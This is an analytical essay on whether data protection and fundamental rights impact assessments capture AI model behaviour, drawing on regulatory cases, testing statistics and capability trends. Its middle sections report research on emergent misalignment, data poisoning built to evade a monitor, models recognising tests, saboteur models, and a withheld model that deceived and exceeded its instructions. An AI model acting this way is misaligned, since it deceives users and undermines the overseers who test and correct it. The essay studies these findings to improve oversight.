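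This work has grown quickly. A deputy commissioner said in May that AI accounted for 25% of the DPC's dealings with companies, and that 79% of those AI dealings concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* puts the number of engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, on all subjects, at 498, and says the DPC started 57% of them.

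Most of the AI cases never became formal investigations. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes a voluntary process in which a company shows Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) a product before launch and the DPC tries to influence the design. Most engagements ended with recommendations. The most common subject was transparency, meaning what a company tells people about its use of their data. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that it came up in 72% of the DPC's decisions. Another major issue was whether companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training AI on personal data.

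The DPC credits itself with "significant improvements" in four areas: legal basis, transparency, data minimisation (collecting no more than necessary) and the protection of children. Some results are specific enough to judge. Arthur Cox reports that Etsy added a help link to its chatbot and a statement of how long the company keeps the data. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* describes changes that the DPC required of Meta and LinkedIn before they trained AI on users' data, including clearer information and protection for under-18s. The help link is a modest change, but these are real changes to products that hundreds of millions of people use.

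The strongest result came from a court case. In August 2024, the DPC asked Ireland's High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its AI tool Grok on users' public posts. The DPC had never used this power before. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* reports that X agreed to suspend processing certain data and later made the commitment permanent. The case changed what went into a model, presumably faster than recommendations would have.

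The DPC was reporting on its own work, so it had an interest in showing that its approach succeeds. Its announcement doesn't give the number of products that companies changed or the number of recommendations they ignored. It also can't show which changes the companies would have made anyway. A company that volunteers to show its product to a regulator probably expects to make some changes, and may leave an easily fixed problem for the regulator to find.

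The review's chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. It has no section on the accuracy of what a model writes, even though accuracy is a GDPR principle and was one of the two problems the Dutch couldn't settle. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) may soon have to look more closely at what AI systems do. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, announced that the commission had been discussing agents with several global technology companies.

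### ChatGPT in Italy and PaLM 2 in Ireland

Italy's data protection authority acted before any other regulator. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and had no age check, and that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

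ChatGPT returned at the end of April. OpenAI had published more information, created a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age confirmation. It offered to delete false statements about people but told the authority that it was not technically able to correct them. The order had led to changes on every other item on the list, but the model still tended to generate false statements.

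In December 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court in Rome. OpenAI had made the changes of April 2023 to get its service back, 20 months before the fine. Other national regulators had also opened investigations, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them. Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report* notes that the task force also produced a questionnaire, which other companies can use as a checklist.

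In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) opened a formal investigation into whether Google had to carry out a DPIA before it used Europeans' personal data to develop its 2023 language model PaLM 2, and whether it had met that obligation. The answer could affect every developer that trains a large model on data about people in Europe, because it would help settle whether they need a DPIA before training or only before launching a product.

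More than two years later, the DPC doesn't appear to have published a decision. Google had introduced Gemini, the successor to PaLM 2, nine months before the inquiry began. A decision could still set a useful precedent, but it will come too late to change how Google trained PaLM 2. Since the DPC is investigating whether Google did a required assessment, Google could in principle win without anyone examining how the model behaves.

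### Why data practices were easier to change than answers

In all these cases, companies most readily conceded changes they could make with a policy or a new screen. Microsoft can set a retention period of 18 months, and an auditor can check whether any older data remain. Anyone can read Snap's new notice, and a parent can use the switch in the app to see whether My AI disappears.

There is no such switch for accuracy. Copilot's error rate depends on the question, the documents it finds and the model version, so a promise to improve it means little without an agreed set of test questions and a pass mark. China's filing rules include both, though one may object to the questions. In the Dutch talks, Microsoft agreed only to investigate ways for customers to evaluate accuracy. SURF asked institutions to send in copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data. This is a reasonable start,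 but people only complain about errors they notice.

If Snap had continued its daily log of problem answers into 2024 and calculated the number per conversation, it could have compared the rates in the months before and after the new safeguards. The ICO could then have asked whether teenagers were getting fewer harmful answers, as well as whether Snap had documented the risk.

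## Can an impact assessment describe how a model behaves?

A DPIA can describe what an AI system is for, what data it uses and whom it might harm, but it can't show how often the system causes that harm unless somebody has tested it. The GDPR allows a company to include test results in a DPIA, but Article 35 doesn't require them, and all four required parts can be completed without running the model.

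### Does a model contain personal data?

A company needs a DPIA only if it processes personal data, so it matters whether a model contains any. A developer trains a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. No single parameter holds a person's phone number, as a database entry would, but some models will output a real person's details if a user prompts them in the right way.

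The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, gives the regulators' common view. A model designed to provide information about the people in its training data, such as one trained on a person's recordings to imitate their voice, can't count as anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract those data from it or that queries would reveal them, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

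The opinion leaves the answer for any particular model to national regulators. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion. He expects regulators to reach different conclusions. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had already argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data.

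To show that a model is anonymous, a developer needs evidence that it resists attempts to extract personal data. Behavioural tests are therefore already useful under data protection law, but only for checking whether a model leaks such data. If a model is anonymous and its inputs and outputs contain no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation. Running such a model would not require a DPIA, even if it routinely lied to its users.

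This gap is smaller for systems that make decisions about people. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) reports that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act also require a DPIA, and that the other three might. The hospital's booking assistant handles patients' names, so the hospital needs a DPIA whether or not the model itself contains personal data.

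But plenty of harmful behaviour needs no personal data. A coding assistant can leave a security hole in the hospital's website, and a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a harm that is harder to spot. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user's investment plans may well be personal data, but even a perfect DPIA of how Anthropic stores them would not reveal the bias. Researchers found it by asking the same question with different company names.

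### What the four parts can cover

Article 35(7) first requires a systematic description of the processing. For ordinary software, this can explain much of how the system behaves, because somebody designed each step. The hospital's reminder goes out 48 hours before an appointment because a programmer wrote that rule, and anyone can check it by reading the code.

The AI assistant learned in training how to handle messages in broken English, and no programmer wrote a rule for it. The supplier can accurately and completely describe the model, its instructions and the calendar it can read without revealing that patients who write such messages end up at the wrong clinic. The only way to find out is to run the model and count the mistakes. Pandit and Rintamäki list 18 kinds of information that go into a DPIA, including the purposes, the degree of automation and any predictions about people, but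 the list does not include how often the system gets things wrong.

The second part of a DPIA, on necessity and proportionality, can do the most about behaviour without a test, because the hospital can decide that it doesn't need an AI assistant. To argue that it does need one, the hospital must have evidence. The EDPS defines necessity as a fact-based assessment that includes how effective the measure is. The assistant is hard to call necessary if it makes more booking errors than the old web form did, and the hospital needs an error rate for each to find out.

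The third part covers the risks to people. A risk rating combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. A sensible team can judge severity by thinking about what would happen. For example, a patient with a suspected tumour who is sent to the wrong clinic may lose weeks. But the team can't work out the likelihood this way. In its decision on Snap, the ICO cites no test behind either the "high" or the "medium" rating for teenagers.

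The usual DPIA method also draws attention away from how a model behaves. Its standard examples of what can go wrong are illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. A booking at the wrong clinic hardly fits these examples, since the patient's details stay secure and intact.

The last part lists the measures against those risks. A file is either encrypted or not, but the common measures against bad model behaviour, such as an instruction to the model, a filter on its answers or a person who checks them, work only some of the time. Listing them shows that the hospital tried, but not that the measures work. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to test their safeguards regularly where appropriate, but it is about data security.

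### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the supplier runs 3,000 simulated bookings and the assistant makes no serious mistake. That is encouraging, but the assistant could still make many serious mistakes in real use.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would still pass every test about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, a perfect result therefore rules out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 failures a day.

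Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Independent tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

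The number of tests needed depends on the scale of use and the severity of possible mistakes. If the hospital's assistant has 400 conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means a mistake every two or three days, which staff could probably catch and correct. For a chatbot with millions of teenage users, or for a mistake that could kill someone, 3,000 tests are far too few.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If fluent speakers wrote all 3,000 test messages, the result is very weak evidence of how the model handles patients who write in broken English. Real failures also tend to cluster. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the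 open internet. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would very probably have missed them, but starting with that partner's tests might have found them quickly.

### Why checking the training data is not enough

A DPIA is well suited to inspecting what went into a model, because it already traces where data come from. Testing the model is laborious, but inspecting its data is not a reliable substitute. Data that look harmless, or harmful in only one narrow way, can have surprising effects on behaviour.

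The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it act more generally against what its developers and users want. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. According to the paper's abstract, which Willison (2025) quotes, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans, all in reply to prompts unrelated to coding. On a chosen set of questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did.

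In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers described two comparison groups. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused almost none when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code and given a reason. That code was as insecure as the code that made the model misaligned, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

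In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the effect under other conditions too, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others. They also found that it could be easy to undo. Further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. The bad behaviour can extend to actions as well as answers. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks while Anthropic was training it. When Anthropic then used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

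An expert would at least notice insecure code. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor built to catch misaligned content. The monitor was similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production, and the researchers let Claude practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker in this test. An outside attacker might not have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic has other defences.

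The same examples can also be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this with small models in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*. They trained a model on examples of cheating, all with a particular instruction, and it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much the same as before training. They then made the cheating examples 20% of a larger dataset and filled the rest with clean examples that lacked the instruction. The rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present and did not change when it was absent.

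Their explanation is that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction. A reviewer who checked each batch of data separately could not have predicted this, and a tester who never used the instruction would miss the bad behaviour. The experiments show that even a thorough description of a model's training data, which few DPIAs contain, leaves its behaviour uncertain. They don't show how often anything similar happens in commercial training, because the datasets were built for the experiments.

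### Can anyone trust the tests?

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several leading models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Current models are probably better at this. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, tests will underestimate its failure rate with users, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

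A developer can also make a test less reliable by training for it. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests. The model then failed that test less often but did no better on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. A law that prescribed a fixed test would give every developer a reason to train for that test.

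There is some evidence that good audits catch at least the easier cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The sample was also small. An audit that missed six in ten such models would still catch all three about 6% of the time.

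Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment. But a measured proxy is better evidence about behaviour than a rating that a project team agreed on in a meeting.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act requires a FRIA based on whether a system is high-risk, not whether it processes personal data, so the FRIA avoids the DPIA's first problem. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry one out before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must do the same. The postponement of the high-risk rules moved this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

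Article 27, parts of which Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, quote, requires six things:

- a description of the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information from the provider
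- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

None of these is a test, though the fourth comes closest because the provider's information includes an accuracy figure. Suppose the hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use listed in Annex III. The provider may report that the software agrees with experienced nurses 94% of the time. That figure could be an average across many hospitals, and agreement might be much lower for patients who can't explain their symptoms in the local language.

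The AI Act mostly leaves testing to the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system against measures and thresholds set in advance, which is closer to what is needed than anything in the FRIA. But the provider sets those thresholds itself, and the technical standards that should guide them are late. The European Parliament reports that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

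The FRIA improves on the DPIA in one practical way. Organisations must usually notify the market surveillance authority of a FRIA's results, as Freshfields explains, whereas a controller normally keeps its DPIA to itself. An authority that received 50 assessments of the same software could notice if 49 hospitals rated a risk as low and one found a serious problem.

An organisation that has already done a DPIA can build its FRIA on it, and some regulators have produced forms that cover both. One from Catalonia, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, runs to 64 pages. It begins with a single description of the data, the processing and the AI system, which both assessments use. The organisation then checks whether the project needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The description and analysis of the AI system take up about five pages, and the accuracy of personal data takes up less than one. The official EU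 form is not yet final. The European Commission asked for comments on a draft questionnaire in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

Other tools concentrate on how to rate risks. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that Catalonia's data protection authority released free software in October 2026 that rates four risk indicators for each right. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, offers a method for EU-funded researchers as advice rather than official guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method uses four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. Ruling out averaging makes sense, because good privacy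 shouldn't cancel out discrimination. Levels are also a reasonable way to express severity, since a loss of dignity can't be measured in units. For likelihood, though, using levels that aren't based on numbers encourages guesswork, which is already a problem in DPIAs.

No organisation has yet had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act, so there is no record of whether doing one changes projects. The Dutch government never finished its similar assessment of Copilot, so it can't show this either.

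### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada has more experience with impact assessments. Since 2020, most federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire about the project, the data, the decision and its effects. The answers produce a score, which places the system in one of four impact levels, and departments must publish the results.

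The level determines which safeguards are required. A system in the lower two levels can decide without direct human involvement, but in the upper two a person has to make the final decision. Higher levels also require more expert review. This is an advantage over a DPIA or FRIA, in which the organisation chooses its own safeguards and then decides whether they are enough.

The questionnaire doesn't require test results. A department gets credit for having a process to test its data for bias, whatever the results. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, its risk score drops by 15%. The directive that mandates the assessment does require departments to test for unintended bias before launch and to monitor results afterwards, but it sets no pass mark.

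It is hard to tell whether the assessment has changed any projects. A department may put a human in charge after seeing its score, but it might have done so anyway. There is no well-known case of a department abandoning a system because of its answers to the assessment. Departments also score their own projects, and a lower score means fewer obligations.

### Evaluations, system cards and GPT-6.1 Astra

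AI developers use behavioural evaluations, which run a model on chosen tasks or situations and measure what it does. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, to look for serious misbehaviour by AI agents. This required only access to the models, whereas a DPIA of a competitor's model would have required the competitor's records.

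Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a report that usually accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card is public and contains measurements, which most DPIAs lack. But it has the same conflict of interest, because the company that wants to release the model chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the report.

Outsiders can offset this only if they have enough access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the report alone and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Still,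 a review of a report can find weak arguments more easily than failures that the company's own tests missed.

The best example of a measurement stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier, especially at handling tasks without human help. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

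The research on DPIAs has very few examples of a stopped project, and a DPIA would have been unlikely to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The model may well have had much the same purposes, types of data and retention periods as GPT-6 Astra. The important difference was how it behaved when OpenAI tested it.

In this case, OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and made the decision. The case shows that tests can stop a release when the company is willing to act on them, but not what a company would do if it were running out of money or about to lose its lead to a competitor. Many companies have safety frameworks that set out in advance which results should trigger which safeguards, but these are also mostly the companies' own rules.

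### Could a DPIA simply require tests?

A supporter of DPIAs could reply that they need only a small change, which is to add test results to the form. The law partly supports this. Article 35 already requires an assessment of the risks, and a likelihood rating with no evidence behind it is arguably not an assessment. The EDPB already expects evidence from developers who say their models are anonymous. The judges in the South Wales facial recognition case also expected the police to check their software for bias, though under equality law.

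The reply is right about behaviour in a particular workplace. The hospital could write 300 booking requests in fluent English, rewrite them in broken English, and give both sets to the assistant. If the assistant got 5 of the fluent requests wrong and 20 of the others, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the hospital would know what to fix. Two members of staff could do this in about a week, and they would learn more about the assistant's behaviour than from another ten pages of description. Regulators should ask for such a test whenever an AI system deals directly with the public.

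An impact assessment works much less well for describing a model's general behaviour. The hospital can't sensibly test whether the model deceives people, helps with weapons or behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer can do this once for all its customers, and it has access to the training process and the model's internals. Article 55 of the AI Act likewise requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, separately from any impact assessment and whether or not anyone's personal data are at risk. The hospital's DPIA could cite the developer's results if the developer publishes them in enough detail.

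A new field on the form would also need a pass mark. Without one, the hospital could write that the assistant gets 6.7% of requests in broken English wrong, rate the risk as "medium" and launch it anyway. China's filing rules show that a government can set a pass mark for a chatbot, and OpenAI evidently had some kind of pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra. European regulators could set a threshold for prior consultation, so that a hospital whose assistant failed more than, say, 2% of requests from any group of patients would have to fix it or consult the authority before launch. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a hospital might choose easy test messages to stay below it, but it could no longer avoid the regulator just by giving the risk a milder rating. The result would apply only to the model version tested, which the supplier might replace a month later.

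## Can an assessment keep up with capabilities that appear later?

An assessment can keep up if somebody repeats it whenever the model changes or gets new tools or instructions. The GDPR relies on the controller to notice such changes, and a hospital that buys its AI from a supplier often can't detect them. Newer rules for AI developers list the changes that call for a new assessment, which helps, but they mostly let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

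### How a model gains abilities after an assessment

Suppose the hospital tests its booking assistant in January, is satisfied with the results and finishes its DPIA. By June the assistant may be able to do things it couldn't do in January. This can happen in several ways:

- The developer trains the model further, perhaps to improve its coding, and it also gets better at something else.
- Somebody finds a better way to prompt it. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that a version of GPT-3 solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model itself was the same.
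- The supplier connects it to new tools. An assistant that can infer from bookings who is pregnant becomes more dangerous once it can also send emails.
- The supplier switches to a different model and keeps the product's name.

Better prompts and tools can improve a model as much as more training can. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements and estimated that most of them helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. A test therefore shows only what a model can do with the prompts and tools the tester tried. If the hospital finds that its assistant can't infer pregnancies, a better prompt may later show that it can.

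### Is emergence real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have and small ones lack. On some tasks, such as adding long numbers, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose steeply. This was worrying for anyone trying to assess models in advance, because they could not foresee these abilities from tests on a smaller model.

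In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. Progress that looks gradual when researchers count correct digits looks like a leap when they give no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that most of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both of them all-or-nothing or close to it.

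Later work supports parts of both views. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit, so some jumps are real. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers can sometimes predict such a jump by training weaker models specifically on the task and seeing how soon they improve.

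The dispute matters less for oversight than it seems to, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A patient whose booking is right except for the day misses the appointment, and a cyberattack that completes nine of its ten steps may steal nothing. So steady improvement in the underlying skill can suddenly change what goes wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful, because it suggests that testers should record partial successes as an early warning. But this only works for abilities that somebody has thought to measure, and nobody at the hospital would be tracking how well the assistant can guess that a patient is pregnant.

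### Who tells the hospital?

The GDPR requires the hospital to review its DPIA when the risk changes, which in principle covers new abilities in the model. But the hospital may not know when the supplier has changed it.

Article 28 closes part of this gap, somewhat by accident. A supplier with general permission to use subcontractors for personal data must tell the hospital before it adds or replaces one. If it switches the assistant to another AI company's model, and the new company processes patients' messages, the hospital should hear about it. But upgrading to a much more capable model from the same company doesn't change the subcontractors, so this rule requires no notice, even though the upgrade could easily be the bigger change.

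The hospital can fix some of this in its contract by requiring notice of every new model version, tool and change of instructions. It can also rerun the 600 booking requests it wrote in fluent and broken English after each notice, and perhaps once a month even without one. This would catch a known problem that had got worse, but it wouldn't reveal a new ability, because all 600 are requests to book an appointment. To find new abilities, somebody has to spend time trying unusual requests, and staff need an easy way to report unexpected behaviour.

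Current practice falls some way short of this. Most respondents in Hansen and colleagues' small survey said they reviewed a DPIA when the process changed. A hospital could honestly give that answer and still miss a new model, because it would see its process for booking appointments as unchanged.

### How much can change between reviews?

METR measures progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). METR (2026) earlier estimated a doubling about every 131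 days for models released since 2023, and the table uses that estimate as a check.

| Interval | Where it comes from | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Basic time limit for prior consultation | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 14 weeks | Limit for complex cases | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | A yearly review of a DPIA | 10 times | 7 times |
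| 3 years | The longest gap that European regulators recommended | About 1,000 times | About 330 times |

The growth rate looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizon of any single model is much less certain. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

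The tenfold figure is easy to overinterpret. A ten-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people ten hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, and they fail too often for anyone to delegate the tasks safely. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The three-year row probably has no useful meaning.

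Models also improve more slowly on work that is hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

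These figures don't measure danger or how well a model handles hospital bookings. A new model might have ten times the horizon of the old one and send fewer patients to the wrong clinic. The hospital's assistant also stays the same while the best models improve, until the supplier changes something. It may then make a year's progress all at once. The hospital should therefore review the assistant whenever the supplier changes it, rather than on a fixed yearly or quarterly date.

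### Would prior consultation work for AI models?

The growth during a prior consultation is less of a problem than the table suggests, because a regulator can examine a fixed version. If the hospital submits one version of its assistant and launches the same version 14 weeks later, advances in other models don't matter. The hospital only has to make sure that the supplier won't retire or alter that version before the launch.

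A developer at the front of the field would lose much more by waiting. If it started level with its competitors and waited 14 weeks while they carried on, it would launch a model with little more than half the time horizon of theirs. It would have a strong reason to rate its remaining risk as "medium" and avoid the consultation. Snap recorded a "high" risk, launched anyway and later called the rating a mistake.

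The regulator may not learn much about the model either. Article 36 requires the controller to send the purposes, the safeguards, the DPIA and any other information the regulator requests. It doesn't mention access to the system, and many data protection authorities have few people who could test a language model even with access.

The United States has tried something closer to what is needed, with less law behind it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed:

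- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access.
- On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it.

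The order's text rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Critics still see a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use secret rules to favour friendly companies. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the system was opaque and "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

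Other critics think the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order creates the structure a workable system would need but does not make it mandatory. Another article in Just Security points out that the president couldn't have made it mandatory without statutory authority. The two criticisms are compatible, since an act of Congress could both make the duty binding and publish the rules. The Center for American Progress itself wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

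The American system has two practical advantages over prior consultation, which are that the government gets to use the model and can decide quickly. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to clearance in 12 days. But a European controller, unlike an American developer, knows when it must consult, how long the regulator has to answer and that the advice will come in writing. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something the public did not know. A good system for AI would let the regulator use the model and keep the European rules on criteria, deadlines and written reasons.

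### Capability thresholds and the EU's code of practice

Leading developers have written safety frameworks to deal with abilities that appear later. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds. The developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and commits to certain safeguards if a model acquires it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and extra filters against such requests. This design change followed from a rule that Anthropic had written before the model existed.

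The EU has turned this approach into a code of practice, which helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers can comply in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compares the code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

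An example helps explain the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A hypothetical developer has a model that can exploit known software flaws, and worries that a later model will find unknown flaws without help.

1. The developer defines measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that its model hasn't reached. Here, that is finding unknown flaws. It also estimates when one of its models will get there and describes the safeguards it would then need.
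2. During training, it runs light tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation or when the model gets a new tool.
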